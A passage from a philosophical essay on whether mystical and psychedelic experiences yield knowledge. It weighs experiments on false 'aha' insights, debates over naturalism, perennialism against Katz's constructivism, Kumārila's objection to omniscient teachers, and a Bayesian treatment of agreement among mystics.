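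Of the 21 statements in the final questionnaire, nine were about facing difficult material, eight about feeling protected from it, and four about avoiding it or finding it distressing. On facing and protection together, 78.8% of respondents scored above the neutral point, compared with 10.5% on avoidance and distress. Just over half, 255 people, said they had confronted a particular memory or past experience. Those who scored higher on facing and protection also reported more lasting improvements in mood and attitude, and the score accounted for about a third of the variation in those improvements. But it added less than one percentage point to the variation already explained by how mystical and how insightful the sessions had been.

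One statement was that the person had seen difficult events from their past more clearly and in more detail. The man who remembered the pillow could have agreed strongly with this whether or not his mother ever touched one. Diehl and colleagues did not compare anyone's memories with records or relatives' memories. Their results may help therapists understand how patients face painful memories, but they are not evidence that the memories are accurate.

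### Whether the view assumes its conclusion

Critics on the other side think Letheby is too strict about the cosmos. He worries that beliefs like the woman's last one are comforting delusions, because they conflict with naturalism. In his survey, he reports the philosophers Greif and Šurkala's objection that nobody knows that naturalism is true. Footnotes2Plato's *The Metaphysics of Psychedelics* (2024) adds that the best scientific evidence also fits various forms of idealism and panpsychism. If that is right, Letheby can't call her belief a delusion just by pointing to science.

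Jylkkä (2024), in *Naturalism and the hard problem of mysticism in psychedelic science*, argues that naturalism allows more than Letheby thinks. Jylkkä starts with the taste of coffee, which science could not teach someone who had never drunk it. If naturalists are right that consciousness is physical, then there is at least one fact about the physical world that science can't convey. Jylkkä suggests that this limit is general. Scientists build models from observations, but they can't learn from these models what things are like apart from being observed. A mystic who speaks of the ultimate nature of reality may be talking about what things are like in that sense, and so need not contradict any scientific finding.

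The two philosophers partly disagree about what "naturalism" means. Letheby defines it as a view on which mind is not fundamental, so the woman can't accept both naturalism and her claim about the universe. Jylkkä's argument suggests only that she can make her claim without rejecting science. Jylkkä also thinks the woman has no way to verify it. She knows her own consciousness directly, by being it, but nobody has explained how this could tell her about the rest of the universe. Jylkkä calls this the hard problem of mysticism.

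Letheby would probably answer that his main claim is conditional. He argues that people can learn about themselves *even if* naturalism is true, which non-naturalists can accept. The woman could also be right about her brother if idealism were true. This defends his claim about the self well, but it doesn't show that such experiences teach nothing about the cosmos. Jylkkä's hard problem would support that better, since anyone, naturalist or not, can ask how twenty minutes on a cushion would inform the woman about things outside her own mind. She might reply that nothing is outside it, because everything is one consciousness, but that reply assumes the conclusion she is defending.

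She may still be able to learn something about reality indirectly. Letheby's survey describes a proposal by the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, who notes that philosophers routinely use facts about experience as evidence for or against theories of what exists. Some philosophers hold that nobody can be conscious without being at least minimally aware of themselves. If the woman really was conscious for twenty minutes without any such awareness, those philosophers are wrong about minds, regardless of what the universe is made of.

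## Whether the feeling of insight tracks truth

Locke thought that being very sure of something is no sign of being right. Psychologists have tested a version of this claim on puzzles with known answers, and their results suggest he was too strict. People who feel a sudden "aha" as they reach an answer are right more often than people who don't. But researchers can also produce the feeling for wrong answers, and perhaps attach it to unrelated claims.

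An aha over an anagram is a much smaller experience than the woman's twenty minutes of meditation, but the model by Seragnoli and colleagues places the noetic quality in the same family of feelings. Puzzle answers can be checked, so if the model is right, puzzle experiments may show when such feelings are a good guide to the truth. If it is wrong, the experiments are less relevant to her experience.

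### Puzzles with known answers

Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, showed 70 students short films of a professional magician and asked them to work out how he did each trick. When students had an idea, they stopped the film, rated from 0 to 100 whether they had had an aha moment, and typed their explanation. The students weren't told whether they were right, yet the average aha rating was 66.5 for right explanations and 52.3 for wrong ones. The feeling of insight was therefore somewhat stronger when students were right, but it also accompanied wrong explanations.

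Of the 1,124 wrong explanations, 417 also came with a strong aha, meaning one rated higher than the average for right explanations. The tricks were hard, and only 654 explanations were right. If half of those were rated above that average, about 327 right explanations came with a strong aha. A strong aha would then have raised the chance that an explanation was right from 37% to about 44%, so a student who had one was still more likely to be wrong than right.

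Danek and Wiley also describe a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Janet Metcalfe, in which people reported how close they felt to an answer while working on a problem. The feeling jumped suddenly before 76% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

The advantage looks larger on word puzzles. In one common type, people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with each of them. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports results from more than 400 people, who said whether they had reached their answers by insight or by analysis. On this type of puzzle, 63% of the insight answers were right, compared with 38% of the analysis answers. On a second type, the figures were 63% and 34%. On the third and hardest type, they were 38% and 19%, so insight answers were twice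 as likely to be right but were still wrong about six times in ten.

Part of this advantage may come from hurried guesses among the answers reached without insight. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* attributes this explanation to Salvi and colleagues, who found the same pattern with anagrams, picture puzzles and fragmented drawings. They suggest that an insight arrives complete or not at all, whereas someone working step by step may run out of time and type whatever they have.

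### How to produce a false insight

Psychologists used to discard wrong answers, so they knew little about false insights, in which people suddenly feel they have understood something but are wrong. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, found a way to produce them. They asked 150 psychology students to memorise lists of ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and to solve four anagrams after each list. One of the four was designed to suggest a wrong answer related to the list. After the gardening list, for example, the students saw the letters of "endanger" arranged to look like "gardener". Many answered "gardener", which has two Rs, although the anagram had only one.

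The students gave a wrong answer and reported an aha on 37% of the trap anagrams, compared with 7 to 9% of the other three kinds. A second experiment, with 150 people online, separated the two ingredients of the trap:

| What people saw | Trap anagrams that produced a false insight |
|---|---|
| Related list, letters arranged to mislead | 24% |
| Related list, letters in random order | 12% |
| Unrelated list, letters arranged to mislead | 7% |
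| Unrelated list, letters in random order | 9% |

The trap worked well only when people already had an idea in mind and then met something that resembled it. Both conditions may have been present on the woman's fifth evening, since a vanishing boundary fits her teacher's talks. But nobody can show that her idea is wrong, as they can with "gardener".

False insights also felt slightly weaker than true ones, averaging 5.8 versus 6.1 on a ten-point scale in the first experiment and 5.4 versus 6.1 in the second. Someone who had hundreds of insights and found out each time whether they were right might learn to notice such a small difference, but a person with one great insight has nothing to compare it with.

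Grimmer and colleagues favour an explanation called the Eureka heuristic, in which an aha is a mental shortcut that signals that a new idea fits well with what a person already knows, including knowledge they aren't consciously thinking about. "Gardener" did fit what the students had in mind, so the shortcut worked normally but still led them to a wrong answer. The feeling can therefore be no more reliable than the beliefs behind it.

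Some of those beliefs may come from hints that people don't remember getting. *Where Does Eureka Come From?* describes an experiment in which correct hints that participants could not report nearly doubled the odds that they would call a right answer an insight. So an idea may feel like one's own discovery partly because someone else supplied it unnoticed. The woman remembers that her teacher spoke about consciousness, but she may not remember every remark that prepared her for the fifth evening.

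### Free will and an anagram

The students who answered "gardener" were wrong about the puzzle itself. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) tested whether an aha about a puzzle could make an unrelated belief more convincing. They wrote 15 claims that are hard to prove or disprove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", and scrambled the last word of each. For this claim, participants saw the unfinished sentence with "oinliusl" below it and had 15 seconds to find the word. They then saw the whole claim, rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and said whether the anagram had given them an aha. A control group rated the complete claims without any anagrams.

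The researchers ran this with 1,500 Americans and repeated it with another 1,500. In a second experiment, some participants solved each anagram together with its unfinished claim, as before, while others solved it separately and waited ten seconds before they saw the claim. The average truth ratings were as follows:

| | With an aha | Without an aha |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 7.21 | 6.35 |
| Second sample | 7.34 | 6.52 |
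| Second experiment, no delay | 7.54 | 6.60 |
| Second experiment, ten-second delay | 6.20 | 6.02 |

With the delay, the difference between claims with and without an aha was small enough to be due to chance. The delay also lowered the average rating from 6.94 to 5.98, about the same as the average from people who judged each claim before solving any anagram for it. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that people use the feeling of insight as a clue to whether an idea is true, and may apply it to whichever idea they are considering at the time.

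The effect is small. In the first sample, ratings were about a quarter of a standard deviation higher with an aha, rising from just below the middle of the scale to just above it. Nobody has shown that an anagram can produce a conviction like the woman's. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a relevant aha might have a larger effect than an irrelevant one, but they didn't test this.

The researchers also assigned the anagrams at random, but they did not randomly assign who had an aha. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may find the missing word quickly, enjoy an aha and then rate the claim as true because they already believed it. The delay doesn't rule this out, because people in the delay group worked on the anagram without seeing the unfinished sentence, so their opinions about free will couldn't help them solve it. Laukkonen and colleagues found that the most believable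 claims produced no more ahas than the least believable ones, but this doesn't show whether each person had more ahas on the claims they already believed.

Something other than the aha also seems to have raised the ratings. In the first sample, claims without an aha scored 6.35, while the control group rated the same claims 5.75. Perhaps people find a sentence more believable when they have to finish it themselves. But the two groups may also have differed, because the researchers excluded everyone who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who reported an aha on none or all of them. This left 443 people in the first anagram group and 807 controls. The second experiment had more evenly sized groups, but only 676 of its 1,564 participants remained in the analysis.

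Comparing the same person's ratings with and without an aha avoids the problem of unequal groups, and the result was nearly the same in both samples. So the experiments give fairly good evidence that completing a claim makes people believe it slightly more, and weaker evidence that the aha is the reason.

### Ideas with no right answer

Unlike an anagram, a film plot has no single correct solution. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed diaries from 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Every evening for two weeks, participants had reported their most creative idea of the day, whether it came with an aha, and how creative it seemed on a seven-point scale. Six months later they rated the same ideas again.

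At first the writers rated their aha ideas 5.07 and their other ideas 3.95. After six months the aha ideas had fallen to 4.59 and the others had risen to 4.33, closing most of the gap. The physicists' aha ideas rose from 3.98 to 4.45 and their other ideas from 3.16 to 3.80, so most of the gap remained. McGuinness and colleagues explain the difference between the groups by saying that physicists mostly work on problems with a right answer and writers mostly don't. They call the writers' initial overrating of their aha ideas the "Aha! glow".

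Writers and physicists differ in many other ways, and both groups were grading their own work, so in a second study 100 people did both kinds of task. They tried to solve word puzzles like the one about cheese, and they thought of unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. Two judges rated the uses for creativity. The strength of the insight accounted for about 35% of the variation in whether people got the word puzzles right, but only 3% in the judges' ratings.

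People could tell their better ideas from their worse ones to some extent, but they relied too much on the feeling of insight. Each extra point of insight on a 0-to-10 scale went with a rise of 0.27 in a person's own five-point rating of the idea, but only 0.08 in the judges' rating. Some of the contrast with word puzzles may come from the judges, because rating a use for a brick is more subjective than checking whether "cheese" fits. Still, disagreement among judges seems unlikely to explain by itself why people overrated the ideas that came with the strongest ahas.

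The woman's claim about the universe is presumably either true or false, like a physicist's idea. But she has even less chance to check it than a writer, who can show a plot to an editor.

### Insight under drugs

William James left the classic record of an insight that didn't last. After inhaling nitrous oxide, he wrote furiously about Hegel, the German philosopher famous for arguing that opposites belong together. His thoughts seemed "fused in the fire of infinite rationality" as he wrote, but once sober he called them "meaningless drivel". He published some of them in the journal *Mind*. Vice's *The Insights Psychedelics Give You Aren’t Always True* reprints a few lines, including "What's mistake but a kind of take?" and one that pairs "emotion" with "motion".

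These notes look rather like answers to one of Grimmer's trap anagrams. James had Hegel's theory in mind, and the word "mistake" happens to contain its near-opposite, "take". Under the gas, this apparently felt like a discovery about reality. Most people can't check a revelation this way because they write it down only after they have tidied it up. The insight could have been sound even if James's words failed to capture it, but the sober James had no way to tell.

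Other people have had useful ideas while taking psychedelics. In 1966, researchers in California gave mescaline, a psychedelic found in some cacti, to 27 men, including engineers, physicists and architects. Vice reports that one thought of a new model of the photon, and an architect designed a house that his client later approved. The client's approval is a limited outside check on the design, but the architect might have pleased his client without mescaline. *Multimodal creativity assessments following acute and sustained microdosing of lysergic acid diethylamide* notes that creativity studies from this period generally lacked control groups and objective measures.

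Hugh McGovern and colleagues proposed a theory in 2024 of how psychedelics could produce false insights. It builds on the REBUS theory of Carhart-Harris and Friston. The authors' replies to their reviewers, in Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* (2024), set out the main steps, which are roughly these:

1. The drug weakens the expectations a person normally uses to make sense of what they see and feel, so more of it seems to need explaining.
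2. Outside the person's awareness, the brain finds a new and simpler interpretation, which then comes to mind as a surprise.
3. The brain gives the new idea a level of confidence, and the person experiences high confidence as a feeling of insight. McGovern and colleagues think that dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, plays a part in this.
4. On the drug, a person has more of these moments and they feel more convincing, so both valuable ideas and false ones are more likely to be accepted.
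5. Afterwards the person remembers the session poorly but is still confident about what it seemed to teach, and this confidence can settle into a lasting belief.

John Kounios, a psychologist who studies insight, told Vice, as an illustration, that a sober person might have an aha moment only when ten pieces of information fit together, whereas a person on a psychedelic might have one when eight or nine do.

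One reviewer, the psychologist Hartmut Blank, doubted that anyone could falsify such a general theory. McGovern and colleagues responded with predictions. For example, people who solve problems on different doses of a psychedelic should have more insights than when sober, but a smaller share of those insights should be right.

Nobody seems to have published that test for any psychedelic, and in August 2026 McGuinness and colleagues still treated the idea as a theory. The nearest results are about performance. According to the paper on microdosing, one study found that LSD made people's ideas more original but less organised and useful. According to the same paper, another study found that people at an ayahuasca ceremony became worse at convergent thinking, or finding the one answer that fits.

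Worse performance doesn't show that the feeling of insight has become a worse guide. Suppose a sober group gets 60 of 100 problems right and has an aha with 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its aha answers are then right 78% of the time. On the drug, the group gets only 40 right:

- If ahas still come with 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an aha answer is right 61% of the time. The feeling still helps people to pick out their better ideas.
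- If ahas come with 90% of both right and wrong answers, an aha answer is right 40% of the time, the same as any other answer. The feeling has become useless.

In both cases the drug lowers the share of insights that are right, as McGovern and colleagues predict, but it stops the feeling from tracking truth only in the second. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to record whether each answer came with an aha.

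### Why feedback matters

Kounios suggests that people trust their ahas because they have learned from experience that the feeling often comes with a right answer. This would explain why the feeling is a good guide with words. By adulthood, people have often found out that they were wrong about a word, because someone corrected their spelling, they misheard a friend or a crossword answer didn't fit the squares. Danek and Wiley told their students nothing about the magic tricks, but the students had handled everyday objects since childhood and knew roughly what those objects could do. The physicists' ideas may have held up better than the writers' for the same reason, since physicists often learn from calculations and experiments which of their hunches were wrong.

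None of these experiments varied how much feedback people had received, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by giving two groups a month's practice on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle and telling only one group the answers. If Kounios is right, ahas should become a more reliable sign of a correct solution in that group than in the other. Even if he is wrong, the Eureka heuristic leads to similar advice. If an aha means that an idea fits a person's existing beliefs, it deserves more trust on subjects where experience could have corrected those beliefs.

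Laukkonen and colleagues mention the mathematician John Nash, who believed for a time that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. When asked why, he said his ideas about supernatural beings had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ideas, so he took them seriously. His argument had some merit, since many of his mathematical hunches had proved right. But, as with Ramanujan's formulas, that record was a reason to trust only similar ideas, not ideas about aliens.

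A good sense for truth in one subject may not carry over to another. In experiments by McGuinness and colleagues, the same people who could sense when they had solved a word puzzle were much worse at sensing when they had thought of a creative use for a brick. A good telescope does carry over to new subjects. In 1609 Galileo showed Venetian senators distant ships through his telescope. The ships later sailed close enough for anyone to see them, which gave people some reason to believe him about the moons of Jupiter.

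The woman has had some practice at understanding her family. Over the years she has probably guessed why a relative was upset and later found out whether she was right. Such feedback is slow and patchy, and relatives can be too polite to give it, but it is a reason to give her sudden thought about shame a little weight. Neither she nor anyone else has had feedback about what the universe is made of.

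## Whether mystics agree, and what their agreement would show

The woman can't test what the universe is made of, but she could find out whether other people have reached the same conclusion. In *Mysticism and Philosophy* (1960), Stace quotes Ramakrishna, a nineteenth-century Hindu priest who gave his temple's cat some food reserved for the goddess Kali. Ramakrishna explained that he had found everything full of consciousness, including the altar, the door-sills and the cat. If people in distant places and centuries have independently reached the same conclusion, she has a better reason to believe it than her own twenty-minute experience.

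People who think mystics everywhere share something fundamental are often called perennialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "perennialism", the claim that mystics share doctrines, from "essentialism", the claim that their experiences have a common core. Constructivists reply that a mystic's culture shapes the experience itself, so a Hindu and a Christian mystic may not have the same experience.

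### The case for a common core

James said in a lecture that mystics show an "eternal unanimity" which ought to make a critic stop and think. In the text reproduced by the Gifford Archives, he finds the same theme in Hinduism, Sufism (Islamic mysticism), Christianity, Walt Whitman and Neoplatonism, the school of the ancient philosopher Plotinus. A Hindu scripture compares the self of someone who knows the truth to pure water poured into pure water. Plotinus wrote that someone absorbed in God is like the centre of a circle coinciding with another centre.

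Stace worked out in more detail what mystics have in common. In experiences he called extrovertive, a person looks at ordinary things and sees that they are all one. In introvertive experiences, sensations and thoughts disappear and only consciousness seems to remain. He compared seven extrovertive accounts from different countries and periods. One came from R. M. Bucke, who was riding home in a cab after an evening of poetry when he saw that the universe was "a living Presence" rather than dead matter.

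Stace's lists for both kinds of experience include five of the same features: a sense of objective reality, a feeling of blessedness or peace, a feeling of something holy, paradox, and the claim that words can't describe what happened. He thought the most important thing the two kinds shared was a sense of unity, which takes a somewhat different form in each.

Broad, in *Religion, philosophy and psychical research* (1953), asked what the agreement among mystics most resembles. We believe trained microscopists when they agree about the structure of cells, but not habitual drunkards when they agree that there are rats and snakes in their bedrooms. Broad also imagined a race of blind people, a few of whom develop sight. The others can't understand what they say about colours. But the sighted few can tell a blind friend what he will bump into if he walks a certain way, and when they prove right,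 he has some reason to trust them about colours.

Broad thought mystics were not much like the drunkards who see rats. Real rats would nibble the cheese and excite the dog, so ordinary observation can contradict the drunkards. It seldom contradicts mystics, because they mostly talk about the world as a whole, except perhaps when they say that time is unreal. But he admitted that mystics are in a much weaker position than the microscopists. The laws of optics explain why lenses reveal small things, whereas uniform training in meditation would tend to produce similar experiences even if they were all delusions. The founders of religions are more like the sighted few, because they made ethical discoveries that other people could later recognise as true. Broad respected this argument but found it hard to say how much weight it deserved.

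The agreement among mystics impressed Broad most. He remarked that it would be odd if intelligent people from such different traditions should "independently have talked such very similar nonsense". He thought it more likely that they had encountered a real aspect of the world that ordinary language was never designed to describe.

### How selection creates agreement

A few pages after announcing that mystics were unanimous, James admitted that he had oversimplified. Christian mystics had included both ascetics and people who felt free to indulge themselves. In India, the Sankhya school taught that reality is of two basic kinds, while the Vedanta philosophers he had in mind taught that it is one. He had called mysticism pantheistic, meaning that it identifies God with everything, but the great Spanish mystics were not pantheists. For them, union with God was more like an occasional miracle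 than the discovery that they had always been one with him.

James concluded that mystics seemed unanimous largely because religious schools had preserved the examples that suited them. He thought most of the agreement would disappear if people took other mystical experiences as seriously, including the terrifying revelations of paranoid patients.

Stace also selected his cases, and did so openly. He set aside Margaret Prescott Montague, who described looking out from a hospital porch and seeing every sparrow and passer-by caught up in a "mad ecstasy of loveliness". She was certain she had looked into the heart of reality, but she didn't say that all things were one, so Stace classed her experience as incomplete. When an account in his main group left out a feature on his list, he generally assumed the writer had taken it for granted or had no occasion to mention it. For instance, Bucke had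 not stressed that all is one, but Stace thought his phrase about a living Presence implied it.

Each of these decisions is defensible, but together they make it hard for Stace to find a mystic who disagrees about unity, because he treats silence as agreement and doesn't count an experience without unity as typical.

### Katz's argument

The philosopher Steven Katz has argued since 1978 that there is no common experience to find. On the view he opposes, mystics all have the same experience and differ only afterwards, when they describe it in the language of their own religions. Katz, in *The mystical is culturally relative*, objects that this ignores what they bring to it. Before anything mystical happens to them, they already belong to a religion and know its scriptures, and they have almost always had a teacher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in three steps:

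1. A mystic's concepts completely determine the nature and content of the experience.
2. Mystics from different traditions have very different concepts.
3. Therefore they can't have a common experience.

The second step is fairly safe, and in 2013 Katz published a large collection of mystical texts to document the differences. Broad had already accepted part of the first step. He expected Catholic mystics to have visions of the Virgin Mary and Protestant mystics not to, and he saw that such experiences could reinforce the beliefs behind them. If a religion teaches that people can talk with saints, its mystics will seem to do so, and believers will treat this as further evidence.

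Katz has to show more than that a mystic's concepts influence the experience, because if they only partly shape it, the experiences of people with different concepts may still have something in common. To support his first step, he argues that the mind supplies basic concepts, such as space, time and causality, that make knowledge possible. This idea comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, but Kant thought all human minds supplied the same concepts, so they can't explain why a Hindu's experience should differ from a Christian's. Katz has to show that concepts people learn from a particular religion shape experience just as deeply. *Hyperkantianism in recent discussions of mystical experience* calls this position "hyper-Kantian".

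In his best-known sentence, Katz writes that there are "NO pure (i.e. unmediated) experiences". Love of All Wisdom's *Mystical experience across cultures* (2022) objects that he assumed what he had to prove. According to a discussion of Katz's *Mysticism and Philosophical Analysis*, he later called the claim his "working hypothesis".

### Infants, heretics and a dog

Newborn babies are a difficulty for Katz, since they presumably have experiences before they learn any language or religion. Love of All Wisdom raises this objection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that an adult could recover such a state, especially after years of meditation meant to weaken the influence of concepts. But a baby's lack of concepts doesn't show that an adult nun can shed hers, and her training also includes being told what she will find when she does.

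Some people without any mystical training are astonished by their mystical experiences. James quotes J. Trevor, who went walking in the hills near Macclesfield one Sunday while his family was at chapel. On the way back, he suddenly felt that he was in Heaven, bathed in a warm glow of light. His surprise is hard to explain if his expectations completely determined the experience. But Trevor called it Heaven, a word he had known since childhood, so his background may still have shaped what he felt.

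Other mystics have contradicted their own religion. The Sufi al-Hallaj proclaimed "I am the Real", using one of God's names, although orthodox Sufis insist that the soul remains distinct from God. Constructivists ought to expect mystics to confirm what they were taught. Katz could answer that no religion teaches just one thing, and that a heretic may have picked up his heresy from a book or a rival teacher. This is possible, but if any experience can be traced to some idea the mystic might have come across, constructivism no longer predicts much.

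In another reply, the philosopher William Wainwright imagines two people walking down a street as a dog approaches. One sees "Jones's pet Fido" and the other sees "a stray mutt". They have different concepts, but in a useful sense they have the same experience, since both see that dog at that time and place. Similarly, a Christian and a Hindu might be aware of one reality under different descriptions. The example shows that Katz's conclusion doesn't follow from differences in concepts alone. It doesn't show that mystics resemble the two walkers, because Wainwright stipulates that there is only one dog, and we don't yet know whether mystics are aware of only one reality.

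Both sides can also study only what mystics said afterwards, and everyone agrees that culture affects those reports. *Distinguishing sources of religion by their experiential differences* points out that whether a reader finds one experience or many depends on how much religious language the reader strips away. Removing too little leaves differences that make the experiences seem distinct, while removing too much makes them all seem the same, because every report is reduced to "I felt different for a while, and then I came back".

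The essay proposes a way around this, which assumes that people can at least tell whether a new experience is like one they had before. If each technique produces its own kind of experience, a Sufi who tries Buddhist meditation should notice that it leads somewhere new. If he recognises the state he knew from Sufi practice, that would be evidence for a single experience. This is a good test of whether techniques matter, but it doesn't test Katz's view that experiences depend mainly on what a mystic believes. The Sufi would bring the same beliefs to both practices, so Katz could also expect him to have a familiar experience. A test of Katz's view would have to keep the technique the same and change the beliefs.

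### What questionnaires can add

Psychologists have tried to settle the matter by giving believers in different religions the same statements about mystical experience and checking whether the same ones tend to go together in each religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Ralph Hood argues that such studies give "strong empirical support" to a common core of mystical experience. The studies could have made a common core look less likely, for example by finding that Christians who felt at one with everything usually also felt peace, while Buddhists who felt that way usually didn't.

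But Stace's list influenced the questionnaires that researchers use. A Muslim and a Buddhist may both agree with a statement about unity that neither would have written unprompted, and they may understand it differently. According to the encyclopedia, brain activity also differs between meditation techniques, such as concentration and mindfulness, which suggests that the experiences may differ too. Even a perfect match between their answers would show only that people in different religions have similar experiences, which a critic of mysticism can accept.

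### The conflicts that remain

Even if mystics have similar experiences, they draw incompatible conclusions from them. Christian, Jewish and Muslim mystics usually report meeting a God who loves and acts. Shankara, an Indian philosopher of about the eighth century, taught that the one reality is Brahman, which has no personal qualities, and that experiences of a personal God distort it. Sankhya philosophers believed in many eternal selves, distinct from matter, while Buddhists deny that there is any eternal self.

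The woman's third conviction belongs to this dispute. She lost her sense of self for twenty minutes and concluded that nobody has a lasting one. John Addington Symonds, whose chloroform vision ended badly, also had trances in which space, time and sensation faded away, along with most of what we usually call the self. But at the end, he wrote, "nothing remained but a pure, absolute, abstract Self". He and the woman may have had different experiences, or they may have had the same one and at least one of them misunderstood it. Either way, their experiences can't both be reliable guides to whether people have a lasting self.

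Some philosophers try to remove these conflicts by ranking the experiences. Michael Stoeber ranks meetings with God that follow a contentless state above that state, while followers of Shankara say that people who meet God have not yet cleared their minds of illusion. Caroline Franks Davis concludes that all mystics really experience a loving presence, and so that Shankara was experiencing God, though he explicitly argued otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is exactly the common core one would expect someone from a Christian background to find. A follower of Shankara could equally tell Christians that they were really experiencing Brahman.

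Alston held that each religion has its own way of forming beliefs from mystical experience and that at most one of these can be reliable. Salamon (2010), in *Light Out of Plenitude*, replies that there may be just one such practice, which people in many religions share. He argues that mystical experience is not the source of the beliefs on which religions conflict, which could come from scripture, philosophy, reports of miracles or the word of authorities. A Christian and a Hindu might each rightly believe that they had been aware of something on which everything else depends, even if the Christian had learned from a creed that it was three persons.

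This could remove the contradictions between mystical experiences, but only by reducing what mystics can learn from them. Many Christian mystics would say that they experienced God's love and did not add it from a creed. And if the woman learned from her experience only that everything depends on something, her claim that this something is consciousness must have come from elsewhere.

### If both are all-knowing, why do they disagree?

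The Indian philosopher Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, who probably lived in the first half of the seventh century, made the same objection more than twelve centuries before James. He belonged to the Mīmāṃsā school, which held that people can learn their religious and moral duties only from the Veda, the ancient Hindu scriptures. Anyone who could perceive everything directly would have been a rival source of this knowledge. *Reverberations of Dharmakirti's Philosophy* describes him as the first known thinker in the Brahmanical tradition to systematically attack belief in an all-knowing being, with the Buddha as his main target.

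Scholars attribute this verse to Kumārila: if the Buddha is all-knowing, what proves that Kapila isn't, and if both are all-knowing, why do they disagree? Kapila was the legendary founder of Sankhya, so he and the Buddha contradicted each other about the self. The verse survives in a chapter of the *Tattvasaṃgraha*, a Buddhist book whose eighth-century author, Śāntarakṣita, quoted his opponents at length before answering them. Kataoka explains in *Is the Buddha just like a demon?* that scholars trace Kumārila's verses in that chapter to a lost work of his.

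The followers of both men made the same claim on the same sort of grounds, so those grounds couldn't be enough to establish it. Kumārila therefore didn't have to show that either man was mad, dishonest or deluded. He relied on the Veda instead, but this didn't end disagreement either. Later philosophers read the Upanishads, which form part of the Veda, in contradictory ways. Shankara took them to teach that all reality is one, while Madhva, in the thirteenth century, took them to teach that God and souls are strictly distinct.

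Buddhist philosophers had a theory of how meditation could lead to knowledge. Dharmakīrti, who probably also lived in the seventh century, called this kind of knowledge yogic perception. A meditator learns a teaching from others, for instance that everything is impermanent, and examines the arguments for it. The meditator then brings the teaching to mind again and again until it becomes as vivid as an object in the palm of the hand. At that point, according to the theory, the meditator perceives impermanence directly instead of thinking about it through concepts.

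Dharmakīrti recognized that a vivid experience can be false, since people overcome by love, grief or fear can see things that aren't there as if they were in front of them. He therefore required the meditator to contemplate something real, and reasoning has to show whether it is real. This makes his theory more careful than a simple appeal to experience, but it also means that the experience adds little evidence of its own. Some modern scholars conclude that, in his system, philosophical argument provides all the justification and yogic perception reveals no new truths.

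Śāntarakṣita and his commentator Kamalaśīla made a similar concession in reply to Kumārila. According to *Omniscience and the Rhetoric of Reason*, they agreed that nobody can verify another person's omniscience without being omniscient too, but still thought reason could fully justify belief in the Buddha's. On this approach, someone choosing between the Buddha and Kapila should ask whose teaching about the self has better arguments. That is a good answer to Kumārila, but a person convinced by an argument against the self has little need to know how many meditators agree with it.

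### Five witnesses

James said that an appeal to the number of mystics has "no logical force". This is too strong, because independent witnesses can be very good evidence. On the figures used for the woman and her husband (a starting probability of 1%, and a 30% chance of the experience if the claim is true or 10% if it is false), one report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If five people, chosen in advance, independently have the experience, the ratios multiply:

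3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99, so the claim is about 71% likely to be true. If the agreement was a coincidence, this is why Broad was right to find it impressive.

Now suppose that a single mechanism in the human brain determines whether all five people have the experience or none do. If the mechanism produces the experience equally often whether or not the claim is true, the reports are no evidence for the claim, and its probability stays at 1%. If the mechanism is three times as likely to produce the experience when the claim is true, the five reports together count only as much as one, because after hearing the first we would already expect the other four.

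Even a small suspicion of a shared cause does great damage. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the five people are independent, and a 1% chance that one mechanism controls them all and gives them the experience one time in ten, whatever the truth about the universe. The probability of five reports is then:

- If the claim is true: 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0034
- If the claim is false: 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0010

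| How the five reports arise | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 243 | 71% |
| Independently, but with a 1% chance of a shared cause indifferent to the truth | 3.4 | 3.3% |
| From one cause that is three times as likely to work if the claim is true | 3 | 2.9% |
| From one cause that works equally often either way | 1 | 1% |

If the claim is false, the chance that five independent people would all have the experience is 1 in 100,000. A shared cause is a better explanation than coincidence, even if it seemed unlikely beforehand.

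Mystics' reports may agree because they have causes in common. Neoplatonism influenced both Christian and Islamic mysticism, so three of James's five traditions are not fully independent. Members of a religious order read the same books and follow the same exercises. Human brains are also alike everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a psychedelic study in which the share of participants who believed in an ultimate reality, higher power or god rose from 29% to 59%. The new believers don't all count as independent witnesses, because they had all taken the same kind of drug.

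Agreement that comes from a shared mechanism can still be evidence if the mechanism responds to the facts, as people's similar eyes do when they look at the moon. Stace gave examples of shared mechanisms that mislead people in the same way. People who take the drug santonin tend to see white things as yellow, and everyone who pushes one eye aside sees double. He accepted that mystics' agreement by itself proves only that something in human nature gives them similar experiences.

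He then considered how a defender might answer. If you see a zebra on your hearthrug and your neighbours see it too, you stop suspecting a hallucination. We also believe an explorer who reports a new mountain in Antarctica, because anyone who made the journey could check. Mystics say that anyone who lived a pure life and trained for years could check their claims too. But an expedition could count against the explorer by reaching the right place and finding flat ice. If someone meditates for thirty years and finds nothing, the teacher can always say that the training was incomplete.

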